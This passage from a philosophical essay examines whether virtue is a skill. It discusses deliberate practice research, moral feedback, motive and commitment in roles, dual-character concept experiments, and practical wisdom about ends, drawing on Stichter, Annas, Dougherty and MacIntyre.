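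Some virtues fit this account especially well. Stichter discusses Roberts, who thinks the virtues of will power are skills because they consist partly of techniques for managing one's impulses and emotions. But Roberts admits people can use these skills for immoral ends, as Augustine's misers did when they kept silent under torture. Aristotle poses another difficulty, since he would call the father self-controlled but not yet virtuous if he is still furious while speaking quietly. Stichter can answer that long practice changes what people want and notice as well as what they do. This is plausible, but someone can also become very good at hiding anger that never goes away.

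Some virtues are hard to practise deliberately. In *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue*, Alfano (2021) points out that a courageous soldier does not want to be in combat. If he seeks out battles to practise, he is more likely to develop a taste for fighting. A generous person, by contrast, can happily look for chances to give. Soldiers can train without a war, but exercises in which nobody will die do not prepare them well for facing death.

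Stichter accepts that if virtue is like expertise, few people will be fully virtuous. He compares morality to driving, where the law requires everyone to be competent but does not require expertise. This seems a sensible standard for blame, although Aristotle and Confucius hoped their pupils would aim higher.

### Does expertise take 10,000 hours?

Stichter estimates that it takes about 10,000 hours of deliberate practice to become an expert in a field. The figure comes from a 1993 study by the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues, in which the most accomplished musicians had practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood. But that was an average, and individuals vary widely. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, where the players who became masters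 reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours. The early research may also have exaggerated the effect of practice. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* calculates that the 1993 study of violinists found a much closer link between practice and achievement than studies of musicians find on average.

Macnamara and colleagues combined the results of 88 studies to see how far differences in practice account for differences in performance. If practice were all that mattered, the answer would be 100 per cent. Hambrick and colleagues report these corrected figures:

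| Field | Variation in performance that practice accounts for |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
| All fields together | 14% |

Ericsson's side objected that many of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice. According to *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Macnamara's team took a general description from the 1993 paper and ignored its stricter definition. When Ericsson and a colleague kept only 14 of the studies, practice accounted for 61 per cent of the variation, after a correction for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had previously used some of the rejected studies as evidence for his own view. They also think the correction was too large, because it assumed that people's reports of their practice were less reliable than Ericsson had earlier estimated.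 With his earlier estimates, the figure falls to between 46 and 52 per cent. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a reply to Macnamara and Hambrick, points out that both were co-authors of another analysis in which practice-related factors accounted for over half the variation in chess players' peak ratings.

Stichter should give up the figure of 10,000 hours, but he can keep most of his account. These studies compare people with one another and don't show that anyone becomes an expert without training. Hambrick and his colleagues themselves stress how much a person can improve. With more than 200 hours of training, one student went from repeating about seven random digits from memory to repeating 79.

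The figure for professions raises more doubt about the model, because living well seems more like a profession than like chess. It involves varied tasks, and the results are often slow to appear. None of these studies measured virtue, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if people differ as much in their talent for kindness as in their talent for chess, two people could work equally hard at becoming kind and one could end up much kinder.

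### Ordinary competence and moral skill

People improve with practice only if they can tell when they have gone wrong. A learner driver finds out immediately that she has braked too late, while someone who picks stocks may never know whether he was wise or lucky. Alfano doubts that feedback in moral life is as much like feedback in driving as Stichter's view requires. Parents may wait twenty years to see whether they were too strict. Feedback can also be wrong. If the police beat peaceful protesters, the protesters would learn from this only that they should have stayed at home.

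Shepherd, in *Practical structure and moral skill*, distinguishes moral skill from the basic moral competence that most adults have. Competent people can usually tell right from wrong and do what is right. Shepherd compares them to a middle-aged father who plays ice hockey with friends at weekends, and morally skilled people to a professional star. A morally skilled person would succeed at a high rate even in difficult or unusual situations. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought there was little room for such skill, because duty is usually plain to anyone who wants to do it. Shepherd disagrees, because he and his friends regularly fail with their children and partners, especially when tired.

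Shepherd thinks people can acquire moral skill in particular parts of life, such as nursing or teaching, but even there it is precarious. He compares it to returning a serve in tennis, where even the best players often miss because they have little time and information. A good parent may have learned how to comfort and discipline a child, but still choose the wrong response when the child makes a worrying new friend. He also denies that anyone could have moral skill across the whole of life, partly because clear feedback on moral choices is rare.

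Stichter responds to the problem of feedback by arguing that moral training should aim at competence, and that people get clearer feedback about plainly immoral acts than about subtle mistakes. Shepherd asks why, in that case, we should talk about skill at all. This is partly a dispute about words, since a competent driver has a skill in the sense of a reliable and flexible ability. But Shepherd's question still matters because Stichter compares the virtuous person with an *expert*. If moral life rarely provides the conditions that produce experts, we can learn more from research on expertise about how to become decent than about how to become fully virtuous.

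### Must experts be able to explain themselves?

Annas, following Socrates, thinks that real experts can teach what they know, grasp the principles that unify their whole field, and explain their decisions by those principles. *Virtue as a Skill* compares this requirement with the demand in modern moral theories that people extract the principles behind their practices and justify what they do. Someone with such an understanding could criticise their community, rather than just doing as it does out of habit. But the standard is very high. Socrates denies that Ion, a performer who can talk well only about Homer, has any skill in poetry. *Ethical Expertise* (Stichter, 2007) suggests that, by the same standard, a mechanic who can fix only Toyotas has no real skill, and a surgeon who operates only on hearts may have none either.

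Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, held that experts no longer follow the rules they used as learners. He and his brother Stuart described how people progress from novice to expert until they simply see what to do, which would account for why experts often can't explain their decisions. Patricia Benner, who applied the brothers' model to nursing, quotes a psychiatric nurse with over fifteen years' experience who says that she can't always justify telling a doctor that a patient is psychotic. "But I am never wrong," she adds. She was surely exaggerating, but doctors and other nurses respected her judgement.

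Stichter concludes that Annas would have to deny, absurdly, that this nurse is an expert. He also cites research, reported by Bloomfield, in which experts were often less able than beginners to describe how they had actually reached a decision. Annas admits that gardeners can be experts without being able to state their principles, but replies that gardening is then not the kind of skill that virtue resembles. Stichter points out that medicine is almost her only example of a skill that meets her standard, and that ancient writers already disagreed about medicine. *On Ancient Medicine* says that doctors had made progress by trial and error, without deep theories. Stichter thinks Aristotle held a similar view of skill and therefore rejected only the Socratic version of the skill model.

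Stichter seems right that people can know how to act well without being able to explain it. A kind man may sense that a widow does not want to talk about her husband tonight and be unable to say how he knew. But explanations may still matter more in ethics than in chess. As Stichter says, a chess master can prove his skill by winning, and there is no equally simple test of whether someone has acted well. If an admired judge can say only that a defendant seemed guilty, we can't tell her insight from prejudice. People also need to state their reasons when they write laws.

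So the ability to explain may be something we need from moral experts without being part of what makes them experts. It doesn't prove expertise either, since the mercenary surgeon can give an excellent medical explanation for an operation that nobody needs. Listeners may also unfairly judge expertise by how well people explain themselves. In Stichter's account of Benner's research, hospitals took nurses less seriously than doctors partly because the nurses could not put their knowledge into words.

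*Knowing more than we can tell* (2017) looks for a position between Annas and Dreyfus. It argues that skilled and virtuous people see situations with an understanding they can't fully put into words. On this view, the kind man's tact is more than a trained reaction, because he understands the widow's silence *as* grief even if he can't list the signs of it.

### Credit for doing the right thing

Moral skill, if it exists, might explain when people deserve credit for doing right. On this proposal, they deserve credit when their moral skill leads them to do the right thing. Horst (2023), in *Moral Worth and Skillful Action*, finds the proposal in recent work by Lord, Howard and Cunningham, but rejects it. Suppose a professor forgets her promise to meet a student in a coffee shop at four, but happens to walk in at four because she wants a coffee. She deserves no credit for keeping her promise,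 because she kept it by accident. Likewise, a chess player who captures bishops whenever he can will sometimes make the best move, but he deserves little credit because he would have made the same move even if it had been a blunder. A skilled player deserves credit for the best move because her skill led her to it.

The proposal handles one of Kant's examples well. A man so sympathetic that he helps anyone in difficulty often does right, but he would also help a murderer struggling to bury a body. He has a kind impulse but lacks the skill to tell when he should act on it. The proposal also does not require people to think they are doing right. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, helps a slave escape although he believes it is wrong. Many readers want to give him credit, and they can do so if he is responding skilfully to his friend's need for freedom.

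Horst objects that people can be skilled whatever their motive. For example, Jenny plays superb chess only because she wants to impress Magnus, and she would stop trying if he left the room. She still deserves credit for her moves. Benny reliably does the right thing, but only because he wants to impress Lucy, and he would stop if he discovered that she preferred wicked men. He seems to deserve no moral credit, however accurately he judges what is right. Horst concludes that moral credit requires virtue, which he thinks makes people respond to moral reasons without needing a further motive.

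A defender could add that moral skill earns credit only when people use it for its own sake. Horst finds this arbitrary, because plumbers repair leaks for money and deserve full credit for their repairs. The defender might then use Stichter's rule to say that the extra requirement comes from morality, just as other requirements come from music or plumbing. Horst answers that chess, plumbing and playing the piano don't require a particular motive, so a "skill" that does require one differs from all of them more than they differ from each other. Stichter thinks this contrast is too sharp, because we also judge tennis players and doctors by their commitment to what they do.

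## Whether being good at something requires caring about it

Horst objected to the skill model because virtue requires a particular motive, while chess and plumbing don't. If he is right, someone can be excellent at an activity without caring about it, but nobody can be kind without caring about other people. In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, Stichter (2015) answers this kind of objection by working through three cases that seem to support it.

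### Half-hearted work, hidden motives and deliberate mistakes

Suppose an expert tennis player can't be bothered today and plays like an average club member. Spectators who have never seen her before can't tell whether she is an average player doing her best or an expert who isn't trying. If she plays brilliantly tomorrow, they will know she is an expert, and nobody will say that she was less skilled today. But a man who comforts a grieving friend half-heartedly today can't prove that he is kind by comforting her warmly tomorrow. That would show only that he could have done it today, which makes his half-heartedness look worse.

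The contrast is less sharp in practice. Someone who has been kind for years is still a kind person after one evening when she is too tired to be kind, and Stichter notes that a player who too often doesn't try hard will start to lose her expertise. But the player loses her skill only because she gets out of practice, whereas a man who often can't be bothered to be kind is already less kind.

Imagine a surgeon who concentrates fully, performs only operations that people need, and heals her patients, but does it all to become rich. Learning about her motive gives us no reason to doubt her expertise. But if we learn that a man visits his sick aunt only to get into her will, we stop calling his visits kind, however much she enjoys them. Aristotle had this in mind when he said that virtuous people choose good acts for their own sake.

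The last case is a chess master who makes a losing move on purpose because of an illegal bet. The move doesn't count against his skill, as it would if he had made it by mistake. But a man who hurts someone can't defend his character by saying he did it on purpose, since we learn more about his character from deliberate cruelty than from a clumsy remark.

Aristotle used deliberate mistakes to distinguish skill from virtue, and Philippa Foot revived the argument. In *Virtues and Vices*, she gives the example of someone who misspells a word on a blackboard to illustrate a point. If anyone doubts his spelling, he can answer, "I did it deliberately," but someone who has acted unjustly or uncharitably only makes matters worse by saying this.

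Foot's example is slightly unfair, because the man at the blackboard has a good reason for his mistake. People can also have good reasons to depart from what virtue usually requires. A woman who tells her husband there is nothing in the cupboard, when she has hidden his birthday present there, isn't a dishonest person. A fairer comparison with injustice would be a spelling mistake that someone ought not to make, such as a clerk misspelling a rival's name on a certificate out of spite. But the clerk can still spell, so Foot's contrast holds.

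### Losing patience on purpose

Robert Roberts, who thinks the virtues of will power are skills, denied that the contrast applies to them. Suppose a nurse snaps at a confused patient who has asked the same question ten times. In the passage Stichter quotes, Roberts accepts that she is no less to blame if she did it on purpose. But he thinks her fault is then a lack of compassion, not of patience, because she could have stayed calm if she had chosen to.

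Patience seems more like a skill than compassion does. West (2023) points out that courage, unlike some other virtues, has no particular end built into it. If courage requires a good end, that end has to come from another virtue. Patience seems similar, since people can wait patiently for a bus, a diagnosis or a chance of revenge. Compassion, by contrast, includes wanting other people to suffer less.

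Stichter replies that choosing not to be patient, when morality requires patience, is itself a failure to be patient. This fits how we use the word. A teacher who waits calmly for slow pupils during an inspection, and shouts at them for the rest of the term, is able to be patient, but parents wouldn't call her a patient teacher. If Roberts used "patience" only for her ability, he would need another word for what she lacks.

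There may be a way to reconcile the two views. According to Chislenko, Roberts treats will power as one aspect of virtues such as courage and patience. If so, the nurse's techniques for staying calm could be a skill, while the whole virtue also includes being ready to use them. But then a deliberate failure counts against the virtue and not against the skill within it, as Foot said.

### Being good at tennis and being a good tennis player

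Gary Watson, who raised the problem of half-hearted performances, suggested dealing with it by distinguishing being good at tennis from being a good tennis player. Half-hearted play doesn't show that someone lacks proficiency, but it may count against her as a tennis player, because a good player is also committed to the game and its "distinctive demands". Watson doesn't list these demands, but they presumably include training, trying to win, calling the lines honestly and turning up for a doubles match she would rather skip. He adds that "good tennis player" works rather like "good human being".

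Stichter uses this distinction to defend the skill model. He thinks the three cases seem to separate virtue from skill only because we judge the kind man as a person but the tennis player by her performance. If we judge performers as well as performances, the difference disappears. A doctor who leaves an emergency patient untreated because she doesn't feel like working is a bad doctor, however well she could have treated him. So is one who recommends unnecessary procedures for the money, as the mercenary surgeon does. The chess master who throws a game is more skilled than a player who loses while doing her best, but the weaker player shows a commitment to chess that the master lacks.

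Stichter also argues that having a skill requires motivation, because nobody becomes or remains an expert without years of motivated practice. In *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, Dougherty makes the same objection to this as to Annas's drive to improve, that something may be necessary for getting or keeping a skill without being part of the skill. The motivation also doesn't have to be love of the activity. A girl who practises the violin for six hours a day because she is afraid of her father may become a superb violinist even though she hates playing.

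Dougherty makes another objection to the point about performers. Even if we can judge all skilled people by their commitment, some of them have none. We can criticize the lazy tennis player for her laziness, but she is still lazy and still skilled. Commitment is therefore not part of her skill, whereas concern for others is part of kindness.

He also denies that we can judge all skilled people in this way. A retired doctor may keep her medical skill for years and, unlike the retired surgeon with the tremor, still be able to do the work. If she spends her days gardening, nobody can accuse her of neglecting medicine, but an emergency doctor who gardened during her shift would deserve to lose her job. The two doctors have the same skill, so something else must expose the emergency doctor to criticism.

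The retired doctor would still be obliged to help if her neighbour collapsed by the fence, and we would blame her if she went on pruning the roses. But she would be failing as a neighbour or a human being rather than as a doctor, since we would blame anyone who knew how to help and didn't, including a teenager who had taken a first-aid course.

### Filling a role well

Dougherty concludes that the emergency doctor can be criticized because she occupies a role. He defines a role as a position in a practice that comes with a continuing task, such as treating patients or making shoes. It need not be a job, since an amateur can be a tennis player. Someone who is merely skilled at tennis may play for exercise or to please a friend, but someone in the role can also play simply because she is a tennis player.

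On this account, being good in such a role requires skill, reliably carrying out the task and, in at least some roles, being committed to it for its own sake. All three of Stichter's cases therefore count against the performer. For example, an archer who deliberately misses in a competition is no less skilled, but he is a worse archer in Watson's sense. The account also has a counterpart to vice. A bad doctor may be able to treat people well but be disposed to treat them badly, whereas someone who lacks a skill is merely unable to do something.

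Dougherty compares the virtuous person to the good doctor on this basis. Virtuous people know how to live and are also committed to living well. He suggests that being human is itself a role, but unlike a doctor's role, it is one that nobody can retire from. This would explain why we can judge everyone morally but only some people as doctors.

Comparing virtue to filling a role well handles the three cases better than Stichter's comparison does. But filling a role well takes something besides skill, so the comparison implies that virtue is not a skill, which Dougherty accepts. He also allows that some roles, such as that of a thief, harm society. A thief might be skilled, reliable and devoted to stealing for its own sake. So being good in a role is not enough to make someone a good person, and the comparison helps only if we know what being good in the role of a human being would involve.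 Doctors largely agree about the purpose of their role, but people have never agreed about whether human beings have a purpose or what it is.

### The champion who plays only for money

Dougherty has to show that in some roles the best people care about the activity for its own sake. He asks us to imagine that Serena Williams wins Wimbledon and then tells an interviewer that she doesn't care about tennis and was playing only for the prize money. He thinks this would count against her as a tennis player. It wouldn't make her a bad player, but someone who played as well and as reliably, and was also committed to tennis itself, would be better.

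Many fans would be disappointed, but this may be because of what the remark would lead them to expect. A player who cares only about money might skip matches that don't pay, retire as soon as she is rich, or lose on purpose for a large enough bribe. These would be good reasons to think less of her, but they are reasons to doubt that she is just as reliable, and in the example we assume that she is.

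Suppose instead that a sponsor pays her to train hard, try her best on every point and coach younger players, and she does all this for twenty years without caring about it. It is hard to say what she lacks as a tennis player. Andre Agassi, who won eight Grand Slam singles titles, has said that he hated tennis. His admission makes his career seem sadder but doesn't make him seem a worse player.

Dougherty argues that if tennis is worth playing for its own sake, a player who doesn't see this is missing something. That is true, but her loss may not make her any worse as a player. A lifeguard who has never enjoyed the sea is also missing something, and he may still be excellent at his job.

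His other examples are stronger. In one, a husband who treats his wife well for an ulterior reason is better than one who treats her badly, but worse than one who is committed to her for her own sake. This is plainly right, because a wife wants her husband to love her as well as treat her well. Tennis fans mainly want to see good tennis. Patients want above all to recover, but most also hope their surgeon cares whether they do. So whether a role requires caring seems to depend on what other people need from the person who fills it.

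Dougherty also mentions Vincent van Gogh, who in Irving Stone's novel *Lust for Life* goes without food to pay his models. Caring may matter here because it affects the work. A painter who didn't care how a picture looked would find it hard to know when it was finished, except by asking what buyers wanted. If caring matters for this reason, the example shows that good painters usually need to care about painting, but not that caring makes one painter better than another whose pictures are just as good.

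It also matters what people care about. A surgeon who loves operating for its own sake might be as dangerous as the mercenary surgeon, because she will be tempted to operate on a patient who only needs to change his diet. Dougherty can answer that the surgeon should be committed to the demands of medicine, which include not operating on some patients. But these demands exist for the sake of patients' health, so the commitment that makes her a good surgeon is more a concern for her patients than a love of surgery.

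### Whether a poisoner misdirects medicine

Most of these arguments assume that skill is compatible with any motive. Will Small and Julia Annas disagree about how far this is true. Small explains the intelligence of skilled action using Aristotle's idea of a two-way power. A virtue is not a two-way power, so Small argues that virtue and skill don't share an intellectual structure and that Annas can't use one to explain the other.

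Annas doubts that skill is neutral between good and bad ends. In her view, a doctor who murders a patient is misdirecting medicine itself away from its proper end, not just switching her skill from one use to another.

Annas (2015), in *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, examines how people can misdirect a skill. A cricketer may become an excellent batsman and then take money from a betting syndicate to play badly at an agreed point in a match. A painter capable of great work may turn out kitsch because it sells. Both learned their skills properly before misusing them. But Annas is more interested in people who misdirect a skill while they are learning it. A painter who only ever wants to sell kitsch, for example, stops practising once her pictures bring in enough money, so she never reaches the standards that a serious painter tries to meet.

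Annas thinks people acquire vices in a similar way, by learning something else without the limits that a virtuous person would accept. This is how she thinks a vice can be learned like a skill, even though nobody practises cowardice or worries afterwards that he was not cowardly enough. She imagines a son who learns his honest father's business but thinks only about how much money it makes. He picks up the same expertise, and also notices ways of cheating customers that never occurred to his father. He wants to make money, not to be dishonest, but he has never learned to see honesty as a reason to turn down a profit.

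This is a good account of how some people become dishonest, and it gives caring a role in acquiring skill. Learners who care only about some further reward will stop improving once they can get it. But the argument applies only when people can get the reward without the full skill. An artist may sell kitsch without mastering the art, but an orchestra won't hire a mediocre violinist. The mercenary surgeon also learned to operate superbly, perhaps because he expected the best surgeons to earn the most.

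Annas's reply about the poisoner recalls Aristotle's remark that producing disease is contrary to the nature of medicine. But Aristotle still counted medicine as a two-way power, and Small can too, since the more a doctor knows about doses, the better she can kill with them. Kindness doesn't make people better at cruelty this way. Annas observes that a cruel person may read other people as well as a tactful one does. That ability can be used to help or hurt, but the cruel person still has no kindness to misuse.

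Small therefore seems to be right that the doctor's ability can be used to harm as well as to heal. Some skills also have no purpose as definite as healing. A doctor who poisons someone may betray medicine, but it is less clear that someone who picks a lock to steal a painting betrays locksmithing, or that an archer who shoots a rival betrays archery.

### What people mean by "scientist" and "artist"

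Watson and Stichter rely heavily on what we would say about tennis players and doctors, and psychologists have tested how people talk about such roles. *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation* (Knobe, Prasada and Newman, 2013) reports five experiments on dual character concepts, which people apply by looking at both concrete features, such as running experiments, and the values those features serve, such as the pursuit of knowledge.

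Phillips and Plunkett describe an experiment in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (2023) in which participants read about George, who runs studies and analyses data for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. They then rated two statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and the second was that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. For words like "scientist", the average rating of each statement was slightly above the middle of the scale, although the two statements seem to conflict.

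Other words produced a different pattern. In one example, Laura has worked in a pharmacy for ten years. She fills prescriptions, explains doses and warns customers about dangerous drug combinations, but she has no interest in medicine or in helping people get well, and only wants to keep her pay and benefits. For words like "pharmacist", people tended to agree that the person was one and to reject the claim that she was not truly one. Natural kinds produced the reverse pattern. When an animal looked like a zebra but had a donkey's DNA, people tended to deny that it was a zebra.

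These results support Watson's claim that we judge some people by their commitment as well as by what they do. *Jack is a True Scientist* proposes that the value attached to such words is a commitment to fulfil an idealised function, which is close to Dougherty's account of a good person in a role. But the results for Laura make it harder to rely on ordinary usage to tell which roles require caring. Her customers' lives may depend on her work, yet people don't think she has to care about them to be a pharmacist.

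Part of the explanation may be that the experiment didn't ask whether Laura is a *good* pharmacist. Someone can truly be a pharmacist but a bad one. "Good" and "true" may also mean different things in ordinary speech. Bordonaba Plou compares "good scientist" and "true scientist" in a large collection of texts, because earlier work suggests that "good" is tied more closely to the concrete features and "true" to the values. If so, Watson's use of "good tennis player" is partly specific to philosophy, and many people would use the phrase for anyone who plays well.

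The stories also tend to combine not caring with poor work. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* gives the example of a physics professor who doesn't care about the truth and ignores all the evidence against her favourite theory. People may deny that she is really a scientist, whatever her motives, because she ignores evidence. An artist in one of the original stories doesn't care about originality and paints whatever is in fashion, so his pictures are presumably unoriginal. To find out whether caring matters by itself, researchers would have to describe two people who do exactly the same work for different reasons.

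Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual character concepts exist. They ran three new studies with 100 people each. In one, people read about a table of contents that listed the wrong sections and page numbers, and they gave mixed answers about "table of contents", as they did about other supposedly ordinary terms. In another, people agreed that a quarrelsome soldier with a poor sense of direction was far from ideal but had little doubt that he was a soldier.

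Their last study used ten of the original descriptions, including that of the unoriginal artist, and changed only the conversation around them. In one version, artists in a café are gossiping about whether he counts as an artist. In the other, tax lawyers need to know whether to give his file to a colleague who specialises in artists. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and these are the averages for all ten descriptions:

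| Statement | When values matter to the conversation | When they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The person is an artist, scientist, etc. | 54 | 59 |
| The person is not | 49 | 42 |

Phillips and Plunkett conclude that general facts about how people adapt their words to a conversation may explain the original results better than a special kind of concept does. The table supports this conclusion, but the effect is modest. Even when only something like tax was at stake, many people seem to have been unsure, which suggests they still gave some weight to what the person cared about.

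Keiser's alternative explanation, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, is that words like "scientist" have more than one meaning. She points out that French and Spanish mark the difference. If she is right, someone who says that George is a scientist and someone who says he isn't may both be correct.

Whichever explanation is right, these studies can show how people use words, but not whether people are right to value commitment. If everyone stopped calling cynical researchers "true scientists", we would learn more about how the phrase is used, but we would still have to ask whether anything was wrong with the researchers.

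### How much of the dispute is verbal

Stichter and Dougherty agree about most cases. Both think that the lazy emergency doctor can treat patients expertly but is a bad doctor, and that a kind person must care about others. They disagree about whether the doctor's bad attitude helps to show what *skill* is. Birondo describes Stichter as defending the view that virtues are "robust" skills, which combine knowledge and motivation. The half-hearted surgeon lacks full surgical skill in that sense, but he has it in the narrower sense of a learned ability. A hospital thinking of hiring him needs to know what he can do and how often he will bother to do it, whichever sense of "skill" it uses.

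Part of the dispute is about facts rather than words, such as whether people who don't care about an activity can do it as well as people who do. Researchers could follow surgeons who finished their training with equal ability and compare those who care about their patients with those who care mainly about money. The important cases would be those in which nobody is checking and a complication is easy to miss. If the surgeons who cared less about their patients missed more complications, caring would matter to surgical skill even in the narrow sense. Counting hours of deliberate practice can't settle this, since two people may practise equally hard for very different reasons.

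But if the surgeons did equally well even when nobody was watching, further measurement of their operations couldn't settle whether the caring ones were better surgeons. One could argue that they were, because a frightened patient wants more from a surgeon than a successful operation. It would be harder to argue that they were better *at surgery*, since a patient under anaesthetic would be equally safe with either. With kindness, there is no similar gap between being good at it and being good in the role. A man who doesn't care how his friends feel isn't kind, even if he is very good at comforting them.

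## Whether skill can tell us which ends are worth pursuing

Even a surgeon who is devoted to her patients may have to choose between a better post abroad and staying near her dying father, and her surgical training did not teach her which to choose. A skill enables people to reach an end, but virtue also requires them to judge whether the end is worth reaching, which is why Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from mere cleverness. This difference may be a bigger problem for the skill model than objections about motives, because even Stichter, who thinks that virtues are skills, accepts it.

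### The match and the accident

Stichter describes the end of a skill as "essentially fixed". In chess the end is to win, and a player can pursue it brilliantly without asking whether chess deserves a place in a good life. Stichter imagines an expert tennis player who comes across a car accident on her way to a match and stops to help, although she knows she will miss the match. She has rightly judged that saving lives matters more than playing tennis, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. It doesn't make her better even in Watson's sense, in which a good player is committed to the demands of the game, because a rival who drove past the accident would have shown more commitment to tennis.

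Stichter's other example is an expert torturer. He might train for years, always try his best and meet every demand of his practice. If he then became wise, he would stop torturing people, not get better at it. So wisdom can't be part of expertise in torture. A follower of Socrates might object that torture isn't a genuine skill, since a genuine skill aims at the good of whatever it looks after. But Stichter makes the same point elsewhere with deceptive advertising, which plainly takes skill.

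These examples show that a person can be excellent at an activity without judging its worth, but judging an activity's worth may still be a separate skill. Similarly, a pilot can fly superbly without being able to read the airline's accounts, even though reading accounts is also a skill.

### Skills with something added

Stichter concedes that virtue, unlike other skills, needs practical wisdom, but he still calls virtues "the moral subset of skills". On his account, virtue is skilful behaviour guided by practical wisdom. He thinks virtue needs this wisdom only because it deals with morality, so by his usual rule the need doesn't count against the skill model.

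Stichter's reply works if people develop practical wisdom through practice, as a violinist trains her ear by playing, but not if wisdom has to come from somewhere else, as a pilot's licence does. The same argument would make being a licensed pilot a skill, since it consists of skill at flying plus a licence, which comes in only because of the connection with the law. That correctly explains the licence but doesn't make it part of any skill.

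In his earlier work, Stichter denies that wisdom is a skill. He describes it as a broad knowledge of what is good and bad for people, and follows the philosopher Susan Wolf in thinking that this knowledge is unified. Knowing what money is worth requires knowing when to spend it on someone's safety, and knowing what safety is worth requires knowing when to risk it. All the virtues draw on the same knowledge, so it can help someone decide what to do when honesty and kindness conflict. Having this knowledge doesn't guarantee having all the virtues, because a timid man may know that he ought to risk his life and still not do it. This is a sensible account of wisdom, but it makes wisdom look more like something a person needs in addition to a skill than like part of the skill itself.

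John Hacker-Wright thinks this difference shows that virtue is not a skill. Schuster (2023) points out in *The Skill Model* that Stichter makes essentially the same point about wisdom and ends but doesn't draw that conclusion. In *Skill, Practical Wisdom, and Ethical Naturalism* (2015), Hacker-Wright argues that anyone who reflects well on how to live must take very general facts about human beings into account. A tennis player can ignore such facts and still win, but a young man who plans to need nobody has to consider that he was once a helpless child and will probably be a frail old man.

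Hacker-Wright and Stichter largely agree here. Both think that someone can't learn whether their idea of generosity is a good one just by practising generosity for years. If a virtue includes that judgement, and the judgement isn't a skill, then Hacker-Wright's conclusion is the more natural one. Stichter can still call the whole virtue a skill, but research on skill wouldn't explain its most important part.

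### A limited wisdom in medicine and sport

Both men assume that ordinary skills leave no room for judgement about ends, but Birondo disagrees. He points out that Aristotle gives human beings a fixed end, living well, and that people need wisdom to work out what this amounts to in their situation. Doctors likewise have a fixed end, health, and have to work out what it amounts to for each patient. In Birondo's example, a competent patient with incurable suffering freely asks to come off life support, and her doctor has to decide whether the pursuit of health requires doing as she asks. Birondo concludes that medicine has its own practical wisdom, which covers the ends of medicine but not the whole of life.

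This is a good reply to the claim that a skilled person only chooses means. A surgeon repairing a knee has to decide whether success means less pain, more movement, or a return to football, and anatomy doesn't settle the question. But the life-support case may show something else. Taking a patient off life support doesn't make her healthier in any ordinary sense. If the doctor is right to do it, it is because the patient's wishes and suffering matter as well as her health, and to see this the doctor needs the same wisdom a good daughter would need at the bedside.

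Birondo's cases from sport are weaker. One is about Samuel Dalembert, a basketball player who averaged 8.6 rebounds a game. Before the last game of one season, a coach told him that 18 more rebounds would earn him a $50,000 bonus, and he had them by half-time. Birondo thinks that needing the money as a motive counts against Dalembert's expertise in the full sense. He says the same about the boxer Roberto Durán, who gave up in the eighth round of a 1980 championship fight, apparently because his opponent's showing off exasperated him. Each man may have let his sport down, but neither seems to have misunderstood what it is for.

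Birondo accepts that the limited wisdom he describes can serve terrible ends. The hitmen of a drug cartel could have it, he says, although what looks like courage in them is only an imitation of the virtue. A hitman might reflect carefully on what terrorising a town requires here and now, but he needs a different sort of reflection to see that he shouldn't terrorise it. So Birondo shows that skilled people often have to interpret their ends, but not that skill teaches them to question those ends. He replies that this questioning doesn't require full practical wisdom either, since people of ordinary character do it all the time. But they often do it badly, and we use the word "wisdom" for the ability to do it well.

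### The child who played chess for sweets

Birondo says that doctors reflect on the ends of medicine from within its history as a practice. The idea of a practice comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), one of the books that revived virtue ethics. MacIntyre imagines an intelligent seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult offers the child some sweets for playing once a week and more for winning, and makes winning difficult but not impossible. The child plays to win. But as long as sweets are the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat whenever it can get away with it.

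The adult hopes that the child will find other reasons to play. Chess offers a particular kind of analytical skill, imagination and competitive intensity, which people can get only by playing chess or some game like it. MacIntyre calls such things internal goods. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, because people can always get them in other ways. A child who cares about the internal goods gains nothing by cheating, since winning that way provides none of them.

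MacIntyre defines a practice, roughly, as a complex cooperative activity with internal goods, which people achieve by trying to meet its standards of excellence. He counts chess, farming, architecture and medicine as practices, but not planting turnips or laying bricks, even though both take skill. He thinks people who engage in practices also change their understanding of the goods involved. Between the late Middle Ages and the eighteenth century, for example, portrait painters got better at their work and also changed their idea of what a portrait should achieve. If he is right, Stichter's remark about fixed ends fits chess much better than painting.

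The example also shows how people can learn to value something through practice. The child had to play well enough to see that a well-planned attack is worth more than a bag of sweets. Nobody could have convinced the child of this by argument. To that extent people do learn about ends by becoming skilled, and the mercenary surgeon may have missed something he could have learned from surgery.

But people learn from a practice only about its own goods. MacIntyre says that the painter Gauguin solved, or failed to solve, the conflict between art and family life by going to Polynesia. Gauguin could learn from his skill what painting was worth, and he might have learned from fatherhood what his children were worth, but he couldn't learn from either how to choose between them. MacIntyre thinks that someone with only practices to go by would have to make such choices arbitrarily. Such a person couldn't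 fully understand the virtues either. Patience, for example, means waiting attentively. A teacher with a slow pupil can know when to stop waiting only if she knows what the pupil's progress is worth compared with everything else she could be doing. MacIntyre concludes that people need to order their practices within a whole life.

He also needs this conclusion because some practices may be evil. He doubts that torture is a practice in his sense, but doesn't want his theory to depend on that doubt. Even if torture were a practice, its internal goods could hardly justify it.

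MacIntyre is less clear about how to order a life. He compares it to a quest in which people learn what they are looking for as they go, unlike miners, who know what gold is before they start to dig. This seems true to how people live, but if they don't know in advance what they are looking for, it is hard to see how they could practise finding it.

### Firefighters and swimmers

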